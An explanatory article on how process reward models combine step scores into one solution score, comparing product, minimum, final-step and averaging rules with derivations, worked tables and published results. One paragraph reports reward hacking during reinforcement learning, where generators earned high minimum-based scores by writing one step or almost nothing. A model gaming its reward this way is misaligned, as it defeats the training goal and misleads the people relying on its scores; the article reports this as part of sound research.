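# Combining step scores into one judgment of a solution

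## Step scores, solution scores and the choice between candidates

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution to a problem. Researchers build PRMs mostly for mathematics, where a language model writes out its reasoning line by line and ends with a short answer that a program can check. A language model that solves a hard problem only occasionally will often solve it at least once in a hundred attempts, and a PRM can help find a correct one. Ranking the attempts requires one number for each, but a PRM returns a list of step scores. The aggregation rule is the function that turns this list into one number, for instance by multiplying the scores together or keeping only the lowest.

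### Choosing one answer from many attempts

The usual set-up goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, to write solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a dataset they released with the paper. They sampled 100 solutions for every training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This improved on fine-tuning alone by about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

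Researchers now call this procedure best-of-N. It samples N solutions, computes a solution score R(S) for each solution S, and returns the solution with the largest R(S). The choice does not depend on whether the candidates agree with each other.

Majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the N candidates, so it needs no scorer. It is a strong baseline. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on seven benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem sampled from a 7-billion-parameter generator. Majority vote averaged 66.2%, while the first three PRMs trained by the team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, averaged between 64.4% and 65.5% with best-of-8. The PRM of the same size that they later released reached 67.6%. A weighted vote combines agreement with scoring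 by adding up the solution scores for each answer.

A selection method can't return a right answer that the generator never produced. Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates has the right answer, is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy of best-of-N and of any vote. In the Qwen experiment, pass@8 was 74.7%, so a perfect selector would have beaten majority vote by 8.5 points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between pass@N and a selection method's accuracy the "generation-verification gap".

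Counting successes in a single batch of k samples gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers usually draw a larger batch. If c of the n samples for a problem are correct, a random draw of k from them contains no correct sample with probability C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k as one minus this ratio. With eight samples, two of them correct, and k = 4, the ratio is 15/70 and the estimate is 0.79. The metric comes from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

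More sampling raises the bound much faster than it raises the accuracy of selectors. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had at least one right answer for 82.9% of competition problems from the MATH dataset after 100 samples and for 98.44% after 10,000, while majority voting and reward models fell further behind. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Going from 8 to 16 samples on a set of hard problems raised pass@N from 60.32% to 68.93%, but raised the accuracy of the paper's verifier-based selection only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

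The generator and N determine the bound, so an aggregation rule can only change how close the selector comes to it.

### What goes in and what comes out

The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution and learns from whether the final answer is right. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the training objectives for both an ORM and a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. For an ORM, each solution has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model outputs a prediction r between 0 and 1. Training maximizes y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r), which is largest when the prediction matches the label. The PRM objective is the same expression summed over the steps of the solution, with a separate label and prediction for each step.

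A PRM takes a problem and a solution of k steps and returns k numbers. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a function from a solution to a vector in [0, 1]^k, whose i-th entry is the score of step i. In the version that made PRMs widely known, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the model predicts a label such as "positive" or "negative" after the last token of each step, and the probability of "positive" is the step score. A single pass over the solution yields all the scores, and each depends only on the problem and the text up to that point. Some newer PRMs first write an assessment in words and then list their ratings, which a program extracts. *VRPRM* (2025) does this for problems with images.

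An ORM, like a PRM, can score a solution at many points. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues made a prediction after every token, and so did the ORM that Lightman and colleagues trained for comparison. An ORM differs from a PRM in its training labels, because every token of a solution has the same target, which is whether the final answer is correct. The prediction at the last token estimates this from the whole solution, so it can be used directly as the solution score when choosing between candidates.

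A PRM has no built-in solution score. Lightman and colleagues noted that comparing solutions requires one, chose the product of the step scores, and called the matter "an important but straightforward detail". Later papers use different rules, which suggests the choice is less straightforward than that. Wang and colleagues took the minimum. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the score of the final step, and *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of k scores. In one experiment, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for three of the scorers it compares and the minimum for three others. It uses the product for Math-Shepherd, although Wang and colleagues had used the minimum for it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists final step, product and minimum as the common options and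 notes that the effect of the choice depends on the PRM.

### Two things a step score can mean

How to combine step scores depends on the PRM, partly because the same score can mean different things from different PRMs. A PRM can be trained to predict whether a step is free of error (the correctness target) or how likely a right final answer is from that point on (the success target, or value target). Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name PRM for the first kind and call the second kind value models, but most of the literature uses "PRM" for both.

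A step's correctness score and success score can differ widely. If a solver opens a hard integral with a valid substitution, but the generator reaches the right answer from there only one time in ten, the step deserves a correctness score near 1 and a success score of 0.1. A line with a sign error should have a correctness score near 0, but its success score might be 0.8 if the generator usually notices and repairs the error two lines later.

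Which target a PRM learns depends on where its labels come from, and there are three main sources.

People can write the step labels. Lightman and colleagues hired annotators to mark each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but did not advance the solution. The annotators saw the correct final answer but no model solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team deliberately picked wrong solutions that its current PRM had rated highly, so the dataset is not a random sample of the generator's work. Only 14.2% of the solutions ended in a right answer, although 73.1% of the steps were correct. In an earlier and much smaller effort, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman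 and colleagues, 2022) asked annotators only for the first major mistake. Major mistakes included any step that makes the right solution unreachable unless the solver undoes it, so even human labels can partly reflect the success target.

A language model can label steps in place of a human annotator. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read solutions in 14 subjects, from mathematics to law, and locate the earliest bad step. The prompt included definitions of good and bad steps and the reference answer. The researchers then checked a sample from 30 questions by hand, and agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. Without the definitions and the reference answer, agreement on the passed solutions fell to 7%. The sample is small, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance. Like human labels, these labels are meant to record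 whether steps are correct, and they miss any error the judge misses.

Monte Carlo labels can be produced without a judge. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after the step being labeled, had a language model complete it eight times, and checked how many completions reached the right answer. A soft label is the fraction that did, so three successes out of eight give 0.375. A hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. The fraction is a direct but rough estimate of the success target. If the true chance of success from a step is one half, the fraction from eight completions has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Hard labels are lenient, since a step with a 10% chance of success still gets a 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Leniency may still be the right policy. When Zhang and colleagues required more successes before counting a step as correct, their PRMs got worse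 at both selecting solutions and finding errors.

These sources produce different scorers. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. They measured performance by average F1 score, which balances catching errors against raising false alarms. Human labels gave a score of 56.5, model-judged labels 46.5 and Monte Carlo labels 40.1, even though the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the other two.

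What a step's score means after the first mistake in a solution also depends on how the PRM was trained. Uesato et al. labelled every step after the first mistake as incorrect, while Lightman et al., Zeng et al. and Zhang et al. left those steps out of training. A PRM trained the second way still scores the later steps of a faulty solution, and most aggregation rules use those scores even though the PRM had no labels for such steps in training.

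### One set of scores, four winners

Suppose a generator has written four solutions to the same problem and a PRM has scored their steps. Candidates A and B have four steps each, while C and D have ten each. B and D reach the same answer by different routes.

| Candidate | Answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Final step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 | **0.692** | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.913 |
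| B | 15 | 0.99, 0.60, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.565 | 0.60 | **0.98** | 0.885 |
| C | 18 | 0.95 ten times | 0.599 | **0.95** | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| D | 15 | 0.99 eight times, then 0.70, 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.70 | 0.96 | **0.958** |

Best-of-4 returns a different candidate under each rule: A under the product, C under the minimum, B under the final-step rule and D under the mean. The full rankings are just as unstable. A comes first under the product and last under the final-step rule, and B does the reverse. The results differ because the rules treat a single weak step, a long solution and a strong ending differently. A majority vote, which doesn't use the scores, returns 15, the answer that B and D share. The final-step rule and the mean also return 15, but from different solutions.

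The numbers in the table are invented to make the rules select different solutions, but this also happens on real data. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026), an independent researcher, took fixed pools of 32 solutions per problem, kept the step scores of one Qwen PRM unchanged, and switched only between the product and the geometric mean. The two rules selected different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems. Both selected solutions had the correct answer on 107 of those GSM8K problems and 149 of those MATH problems. On the remaining 14 and 67, at least one of the two had a wrong answer.

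## Product and minimum: a solution is right only if every step is

A derivation with one false line is invalid, however good its other lines are. The product and the minimum both build on this principle. A perfect PRM would score every correct step 1 and every wrong step 0, so either rule would give 1 to a flawless solution and 0 to any other. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that with perfect step labels both rules estimate a solution's correctness without bias. The rules differ only when some scores lie between 0 and 1, and the choice between them then depends on what those scores mean.

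### The product as a probability

For a solution of k steps, let C₁, …, C_k be the events that step 1, …, step k is free of error. The chain rule of probability gives

P(C₁, C₂, …, C_k) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(C_k | C₁, …, C_{k−1}),

where the bar means "given". The left side is the probability that all the steps are correct. If each score p_i is the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps are, then the product p₁p₂…p_k is exactly this probability.

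Multiplying step scores gives the probability that every step is right, even when errors are dependent, if each score is the probability that its step is right given that all earlier steps are right. Suppose the first step of a two-step solution is right with probability 0.8, and the second is right with probability 0.9 if the first is right but only 0.1 if the first is wrong. The second step depends heavily on the first, and the probability that both are right is still 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying unconditional scores, however, does assume independence. The unconditional probability that the second step is right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and multiplying this by 0.8 gives 0.592, well below the true value.

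Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability under the PRM that every step is correct. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) write out the same product in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step adds a penalty of −log p_i, and the solution with the smallest total penalty ranks first. A step at 0.95 adds 0.051 and a step at 0.50 adds 0.693, so one step at 0.50 lowers the score as much as thirteen or fourteen steps at 0.95.

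Even with well-trained conditional scores, the identity does not fully apply, because the chain rule needs every factor to be based on the same information, and a PRM usually scores each step using only the text up to that step. Later steps can lower the product but never raise it, since no score exceeds 1. Suppose step 2 is a doubtful piece of algebra with a score of 0.6, and step 7 confirms the result by substituting it back into the original equation. A reader of the whole solution would now trust step 2, but the product stays at or below 0.6 even if step 7 scores 1. Contradictions are less of a problem, because if step 7 conflicts with step 2, then step 7 must be wrong given that step 2 is right, and a good conditional score for step 7 is close to 0.

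### Labels that stop at the first error

A PRM can learn the condition "given that all earlier steps are correct" from how people label its training data. Lightman and colleagues' annotators mostly stopped at the first negative step, so nearly every step they labelled follows only accepted steps. A PRM that fits these labels therefore estimates the conditional probability needed for the chain rule.

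The team also said that stopping there kept annotation costs down and the comparison with outcome supervision simple. When a solution is wrong, both kinds of label show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Two later papers give a conceptual reason. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that whether a step is correct can become ambiguous after the first error, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues that later steps inherit the error. For example, a step can follow validly from a false equation and still give a wrong result.

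Conditional scores also give a probability for each possible position of the first error. The first error is at step j if steps 1 to j−1 are correct and step j is not, so

P(first error at step j) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_{j−1} × (1 − p_j),

and the probability of no error at all is the full product. Candidate B in the table of four candidates had the step scores 0.99, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.98. The first error is at step 1 with probability 0.010, at step 2 with 0.396, at step 3 with 0.018 and at step 4 with 0.012. The remaining 0.565 is the product, and the five numbers add up to 1 apart from rounding.

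The logarithm of this expression is log p₁ + … + log p_{j−1} + log(1 − p_j). This is the usual PRM training objective with labels of 1 before the first error, 0 at the error and no labels afterwards. Training a two-label PRM on such data therefore maximizes the likelihood of the first error's position. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* interprets the objective this way and uses the formula to train a PRM without human labels. A language model reads a solution with a plus sign after each step before a candidate position and a minus sign at that position. The sum of the signs' log-probabilities is the position's score, and the PRM learns to favor positions with high scores. The language model reads about 13 solutions together on average, because it judges them better jointly than one at a time. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the trained PRM's F1 scores were 8.5 to 13.3 points above those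 of the same language model judging each solution alone.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies step probabilities, but its product estimates the chance that a solution reaches the right answer, whereas Lightman and colleagues estimated the chance that it contains no errors. A solution enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer reach the right answer. The paper defines h(t), which statisticians call a hazard, as the probability that step t enters a wrong state given that no earlier step has done so. The solution score is the product of 1 − h(t) over all T steps, which is the probability of never entering a wrong state. Training raises this product for solutions with right answers. For the others, it lowers the product and raises the likelihood that the first wrong state falls at the labelled step. In best-of-32 on 500 MATH problems, a scorer of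 this kind built on a 3-billion-parameter model reached 56.6%, against 55.2% for an ordinary PRM built on the same model and trained on the same data, a gap of seven problems. With eight candidates, the ordinary PRM was ahead by six problems, 54.2% to 53.0%.

Ye and colleagues note that if every step has the same chance of error, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. Their test sample from PRM800K had 1,152 steps, of which 129, or 11.2%, contained an error. At that constant rate, a ten-step solution would have a 0.888¹⁰, or about 0.30, probability of containing no errors, and half of all first errors would occur within the first six steps. PRM800K over-represents wrong solutions, so these rates describe the dataset better than they describe ordinary output.

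### Where the product misleads

A PRM can learn a different probability if its training data is labelled differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels prefixes, each running from the start of the solution through a given step. If a prefix contains an error, so does every longer prefix. Uesato and colleagues produced much the same pattern of labels in 2022 by marking every step after the first mistake as incorrect. A PRM trained on such labels estimates the probability that steps 1 to t are all correct, which is already a joint probability.

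Multiplying these scores counts the chance of an early error more than once. If a solution has three steps, each correct with probability 0.9 given that the earlier ones are, the ideal prefix scores are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The last score is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and it is also the minimum, because ideal prefix scores never rise. The minimum is therefore the exact rule for this kind of PRM, while the product, 0.531, is too low.

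Real PRMs may mix the two kinds of score, since nothing forces a neural network to follow the condition in its training data. Suppose a solution introduces a dubious formula and uses it in the next two steps. Ideal conditional scores might be 0.7, 0.99 and 0.99, with a product of 0.69. A PRM that also lowers the scores of the steps that use the formula might give 0.7 all three times. The product then drops to 0.34, although only the formula is in doubt.

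Multiplying step scores also compounds calibration errors. If the true conditional probability is 0.99 at every step and the PRM estimates 0.97, a ten-step solution scores 0.737 instead of 0.904, so an error of two percentage points per step grows to almost 17 for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues observed that their large PRM was slightly biased in the other direction, towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM assigned more than 20% probability to a negative label.

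Selection only requires ranking the candidates correctly, so some distortions are harmless. If the PRM outputs the square root of every true probability, each product becomes the square root of the true product and the ranking stays the same. If it multiplies every probability by 0.98, candidates with equal numbers of steps keep their order, but longer candidates score lower relative to shorter ones. Most distortions are less regular and can reorder candidates of any length. The product of success scores can't be read as the probability that every step is correct, because success scores don't estimate the correctness of a step.

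### The minimum as an upper limit

Now suppose the scores are unconditional, so p_i is the probability that step i is correct whatever happened before it. Without further information about how errors go together, nobody can compute the probability that all the steps are correct. It is still possible to limit it from both sides. A solution with no errors has no error at step i, so the probability of a flawless solution can't exceed p_i. This holds for every step and therefore for the lowest score. In the other direction, the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate error probabilities, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_k). Together these give the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

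max(0, p₁ + … + p_k − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all steps correct) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_k).

If each of ten steps has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the probability that all ten are correct has a lower bound of 9.5 − 9 = 0.50 and an upper bound of 0.95. If errors are independent, it is the product, 0.599. The lower bound holds when no two errors occur in the same solution, because the ten 5% risks then add up to 50%. The upper bound holds when errors always occur together, so that 5% of solutions are wrong at every step and the other 95% have no errors.

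| Ten step scores | Lower bound | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 ten times | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 nine times, 0.70 once | 0.61 | 0.639 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 ten times | 0 | 0.028 | 0.70 |

The minimum is thus the most optimistic estimate that the scores allow. It is close to the truth if one step carries nearly all the risk, as in the second row, or if all the doubts have a single cause, such as a misread problem statement, which can spoil every line at once. With conditional scores the minimum is still an upper limit, because multiplying by numbers no greater than 1 can't increase a product. But the limit isn't needed then, since the product gives the probability itself.

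### When the minimum ranks more safely

A rule can estimate a probability poorly and still rank candidates well. Any distortion that preserves the order of step scores also preserves the order of their minima. The PRM can therefore be far too confident without changing how the minimum ranks solutions, as long as it is too confident in the same way everywhere.

The product lacks this protection, so an overconfident PRM can change which candidate it ranks higher. Suppose the steps of candidate X have true conditional probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90, and those of candidate Y have 0.99 and 0.80. X is slightly better, with a product of 0.810 against 0.792. An overconfident PRM might report 0.95 for a true probability of 0.80, 0.96 for 0.90 and 0.995 for 0.99. The products become 0.922 for X and 0.945 for Y, which wrongly ranks Y higher. The minimum ranks X higher with either set of numbers.

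The minimum is also safer if the PRM lowers the scores of several steps for the same possible error, as with the dubious formula above, or if each score refers to a whole prefix. It also avoids the product's automatic penalty for additional steps, which is the main reason Feng and colleagues think it suits success scores better than the product does.

The minimum ignores every score except the lowest. In the table above, a solution with one doubtful step and a solution with ten doubtful steps have the same minimum, 0.70. Under the product, the first is more than twenty times as likely to be flawless. If the ten doubts have separate causes, the product is right and the minimum misses a large difference. An error in the lowest score also directly affects a ranking by the minimum. A false alarm distorts the product almost as much, but under the product several moderate scores can still outweigh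 a small difference between two solutions' lowest scores.

So the product is the better rule when the correctness scores are conditional and well calibrated. The minimum is a sensible precaution when a researcher trusts the order of the scores more than their values. Neither argument shows how large the difference between the two rules will be in practice.

### The four-way test of 2023

Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum directly in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their PRM, fine-tuned from GPT-4, predicted whether each step was positive, neutral or negative, so they also had to decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

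The annotators' instructions treated neutral steps as valid but making no progress, while the paper's main text describes them as possibly "subtly misleading" or as technically valid but poor suggestions. The label let the team put off deciding how to treat such steps until test time. If neutral counts as positive, the step score is the probability that the step contains no error, which is what the chain rule requires. If neutral counts as negative, the score is the probability that the step is both correct and useful, so an entirely correct solution can score low.

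If the PRM gives a routine restatement of the problem 70% positive, 28% neutral and 2% negative, the step scores 0.98 under the first convention and 0.70 under the second. Five such steps have a product of 0.90 or 0.17 and a minimum of 0.98 or 0.70. The product is much more sensitive to the convention because it compounds the lower scores of harmless but idle steps. The minimum can also be misleading if the lowest score comes from an idle step and hides a more serious doubt about another step.

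For each of 500 MATH problems, the team sampled 1,860 solutions and used each of the four scoring strategies to select one. The percentages below are the team's, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% (391) | 77.6% (388) |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% (387) | 77.8% (389) |

The team called the differences minor and used the top-left combination for the rest of the paper. Its 78.2% became the headline result.

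An accuracy of 78.2% on 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.782 × 0.218 / 500), or 1.85 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.6 points on either side. That interval applies to a single accuracy and is too wide for comparing the two rules, because both chose from the same solutions to the same problems. The comparison depends only on the problems that one rule solved and the other missed.

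With neutral counted as positive, the product solved three more problems than the minimum. Count a problem that only one rule solved as a win for that rule. In the best case for the product, it had three wins and the minimum had none. If the rules were equally good, each win would be equally likely to go to either rule, and all three would go to the same rule one time in four. If the product had 12 wins and the minimum had 9, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about two times in three. The largest gap in the table is four problems, and even four wins to none would arise by chance one time in eight, so none of these differences is convincing, however the wins are divided.

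The result is better used to bound how much the choice of rule can have mattered in this setting. Suppose the two rules differed in outcome on 25 of the 500 problems. The standard error of the difference would then be one percentage point, and a 95% interval for the product's advantage would run from about −1.4 to +2.6 points. At that rate of disagreement, distinguishing a true gap of 0.6 points from noise would take more than 5,000 problems. The test is therefore evidence against a large difference, but if there is a small one, it doesn't show which rule is better. It also covers only one generator and one PRM, trained on human correctness labels.

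The 78.2% is now out of date as a measure of ability. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ten PRMs each selected right answers to between 86% and 88% of the same 500 problems, choosing from just eight solutions per problem by a 7-billion-parameter generator. The four-way test still matters because later researchers relied on it when choosing a rule.

### How the minimum spread

Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues adopted the minimum for Math-Shepherd, citing as precedent Lightman and colleagues, who had tested the minimum but chosen the product. The Math-Shepherd paper gives no other argument for the rule, and none follows from its Monte Carlo labels. These labels measure whether a step can lead to the right final answer, so neither the chain rule nor the Fréchet bounds connect the lowest score to the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues also found little difference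 between using two label classes and three. They trained their PRM with two, so they didn't have to decide how to treat neutral steps.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues used the minimum for both PRMs in their main comparison, one trained on PRM800K and the other on Math-Shepherd data, and unlike Wang and colleagues, they gave evidence for that choice. For the PRM800K scorer, the minimum was best overall, with the product about as good. For the Math-Shepherd scorer, the product did consistently badly, and the minimum did better than the product but worse than the final step's score. The near-tie on PRM800K came from much smaller models than the 2023 result, but agrees with it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also cites earlier work that had found the minimum and the product comparable, then tests several rules itself.

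In 2025 Zeng and colleagues considered the minimum, the final step and the average for VersaPRM, but not the product. Their scores estimate whether each step is logical and follows from the previous ones, so the product was at least as suitable as the rules they considered. The same year, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen wrote that the product and the minimum are generally acceptable when each score is the probability that a particular step is correct, and advised against both for Monte Carlo estimates. In their experiments, PRMs trained on human or model-judged labels did better with these two rules than with the final step's score.

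The minimum is also used in reinforcement learning, where a generator is trained to earn higher scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses PURE, a method by Cheng and colleagues that takes an approximate minimum of the step rewards as the return for a whole solution. This helps delay, but doesn't prevent, reward hacking, in which the generator learns to earn high scores without solving more problems. Some generators in these experiments still ended up writing a single sensible step and stopping, or writing almost nothing, which leaves few steps that could lower the minimum.

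The same paper compared only the product and the final step's score for choosing between finished solutions. It left out the minimum, citing Lightman and colleagues' finding that the minimum and the product hardly differ. But that finding came from a PRM trained on human labels, while the new PRM was trained on a language model's judgments. The three-problem gap found in 2023 doesn't show whether the two rules are equally close for the new PRM, which would have to be tested.

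## Averages and the effect of solution length

Under the product and the minimum, one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. An average counts every step, so many good steps can outweigh a bad one. Averages also respond differently to length. Most solution scores change with the number of steps even when the quality of the steps stays the same, with longer solutions raising some scores and lowering others.

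### Rules that average or count

In the table, p₁, …, p_k are the step scores of a solution with k steps. A step passes if its score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

| Rule | Solution score | Can a good step make up for a bad one? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + p_k) / k | Yes, fully |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × p_k)^(1/k) | Partly |
| Share of steps passed | number of passing steps / k | Yes, one for one |
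| Confidence-weighted mean | (w₁p₁ + … + w_kp_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k) | Yes, if its score is a confident one |
| Maximum | highest step score | Yes, one good step is enough |
| First-error position | position of the first failing step / k, or 1 if every step passes | No |

Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one step cancels a loss of 0.1 on any other. The geometric mean is harsher on low scores because it depends on ratios. To offset a halved score, another score would have to double, which a score of 0.95 can't do because the maximum is 1. In a solution with k steps, a single score p limits the geometric mean to p^(1/k), so a five-step solution with one step at 0.05 can't score above 0.55. The share of steps passed depends only on whether each score clears a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.51 counts as much as 0.99.

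The confidence-weighted mean needs a measure of the PRM's confidence in each step score p. A simple choice is the weight |2p − 1|, which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to 0 when p is 0.5. The scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 have an arithmetic mean of 0.84 but a confidence-weighted mean of 0.95, because the doubtful step has no weight. Ignoring that step is reasonable if 0.5 means that the PRM can't assess it, perhaps because the notation is unfamiliar, but it is a mistake if half of the steps with that score are wrong.

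The maximum uses only the highest step score, which belongs to the best step when scores measure correctness and to the worst step when they measure faults. If each fault score is 1 − p, ranking solutions by their highest fault score gives the same order as ranking them by their minimum p.

The first-error position does not depend on the steps after the first failing one, which suits PRMs whose training data had no labels for those steps. But the version in the table gives a solution whose only error is in its last step a score of k/k = 1, the same as a flawless solution. Dividing the number of steps before the error by k instead removes the tie.

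The appropriate rule depends on whether later work can repair a fault. In a proof it can't, unless the writer withdraws the false line, so an average is hard to defend there except as a way to reduce noise. In a long agent task, a language model works through a series of commands or searches. A command that fails with an error message wastes some time, but the next command can replace it. An average describes such work fairly well, but the minimum is more suitable when an action is irreversible, like deleting the only copy of a file. The maximum suits a search that needs only one success, such as testing numbers until one refutes a conjecture. For redundancy, an average is useful because ten idle steps are worse than one, and the average redundancy score estimates how much of the solution is idle.

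### How the number of steps moves each rule

If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.74 over 10 steps and 0.40 over 30. With calibrated conditional scores, this drop is correct because a longer derivation has more chances for error. If the step scores are consistently too low, part of the drop is length bias, a change in the solution score caused by the number of steps rather than their quality.

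The minimum stays at 0.97 in this example, but in practice it also tends to fall with length, because each additional step is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a failing score to 2% of correct steps, independently of each other. Taking the minimum then rejects 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of sound 10-step solutions and 45% of sound 30-step solutions. This does the most harm when a long, sound candidate competes with a short, faulty one whose error the PRM misses.

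Averages have the opposite problem, because a real error lowers the average less in a longer solution. The next table compares a short and a long solution. In both, the third step scores 0.05 and every other step scores 0.95. The last column is for a solution with no bad step.

| Rule | 5 steps, one bad | 30 steps, one bad | 30 steps, none bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
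| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Share of steps passed | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First-error position | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.215 |

The long faulty solution has one step at 0.05 and the rest at 0.95. Its arithmetic mean is 0.92, which is higher than that of a short sound solution whose steps all score 0.90. The confidence-weighted mean equals the arithmetic mean here, since 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from 0.5. A faulty solution with this pattern of scores has a higher arithmetic mean than the sound one once it has more than 18 steps, and a higher geometric mean once it has more than 54.

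The geometric mean corrects the product of a solution's k step scores for length by taking its k-th root. This doesn't change the order of candidates with the same number of steps, so the two rules can disagree only about candidates of different lengths. Ties aside, length therefore accounts for every change of selection that Zheng found in *StrictPRMBench* by switching between these two rules.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

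All these calculations take the number of steps as given, but that number depends on the rule used to split the text. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every blank line. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) recommends splitting at line breaks or full stops, and its experiments used either blank lines or markers such as "Step 1:", depending on the generator. When blank lines separate the steps, a generator that writes short paragraphs produces solutions with more steps than one that writes the same argument in long paragraphs.

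Suppose a solution has ten steps, each scored 0.95, and the steps are merged in pairs. If the scores are ideal conditional probabilities, each merged step scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The product stays at 0.599, because the chain rule gives the same result however the solution is divided into steps. The minimum and both means fall from 0.95 to 0.9025, although the text of the solution hasn't changed.

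Real PRMs may not adjust their scores to the size of a step in this way. Suppose a PRM gives about 0.97 to any unremarkable piece of text, regardless of its length. Splitting ten such steps into twenty lowers the product from 0.74 to 0.54 but does not change the minimum or the means. Which rule is unaffected by splitting a solution differently therefore depends on how the PRM responds to step size. Researchers can measure this by dividing the same solutions into steps in several ways and comparing the scores.

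The arithmetic mean has a further problem when some parts of a solution are divided into more steps than others. In the five-step example above, with one step at 0.05 and four at 0.95, splitting each of the good steps in two raises the mean from 0.77 to 0.85 if the pieces keep their scores. Extra steps in the easy parts therefore make an error in the hard part count for less.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, merged steps, split steps and inserted noise in ProcessBench solutions to test how sensitive PRMs are to the way a solution is cut into steps. The F1 score for finding the first error fell by an average of 7.5% of its original value for ordinary PRMs and 5.2% for the paper's own design. In one configuration, an ordinary PRM's score fell from 50.7 to 44.7 on the GSM8K problems. The test measured only error detection, so it doesn't show how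 much the cuts change which solution a rule selects.

### Three comparisons of the rules

Ablations, which swap one component and keep the rest, have compared averages with other rules in quite different settings. Xia and colleagues wanted to grade reasoning rather than pick answers. They trained their evaluator, ReasonEval, on PRM800K to give each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. A step's validity score is the sum of its positive and neutral probabilities, and its redundancy score is the neutral probability alone. For a whole solution, they took the minimum of the validity scores and the maximum of the redundancy scores, then compared each with the arithmetic and geometric means.

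To test validity, Xia and colleagues used 159 solutions, 83 of which contained a wrong step. All 159 had the right final answer, so an evaluator couldn't use the answer to spot the faulty ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty solution gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They reported that the minimum had a much higher AUC than either average for all seven versions of ReasonEval.

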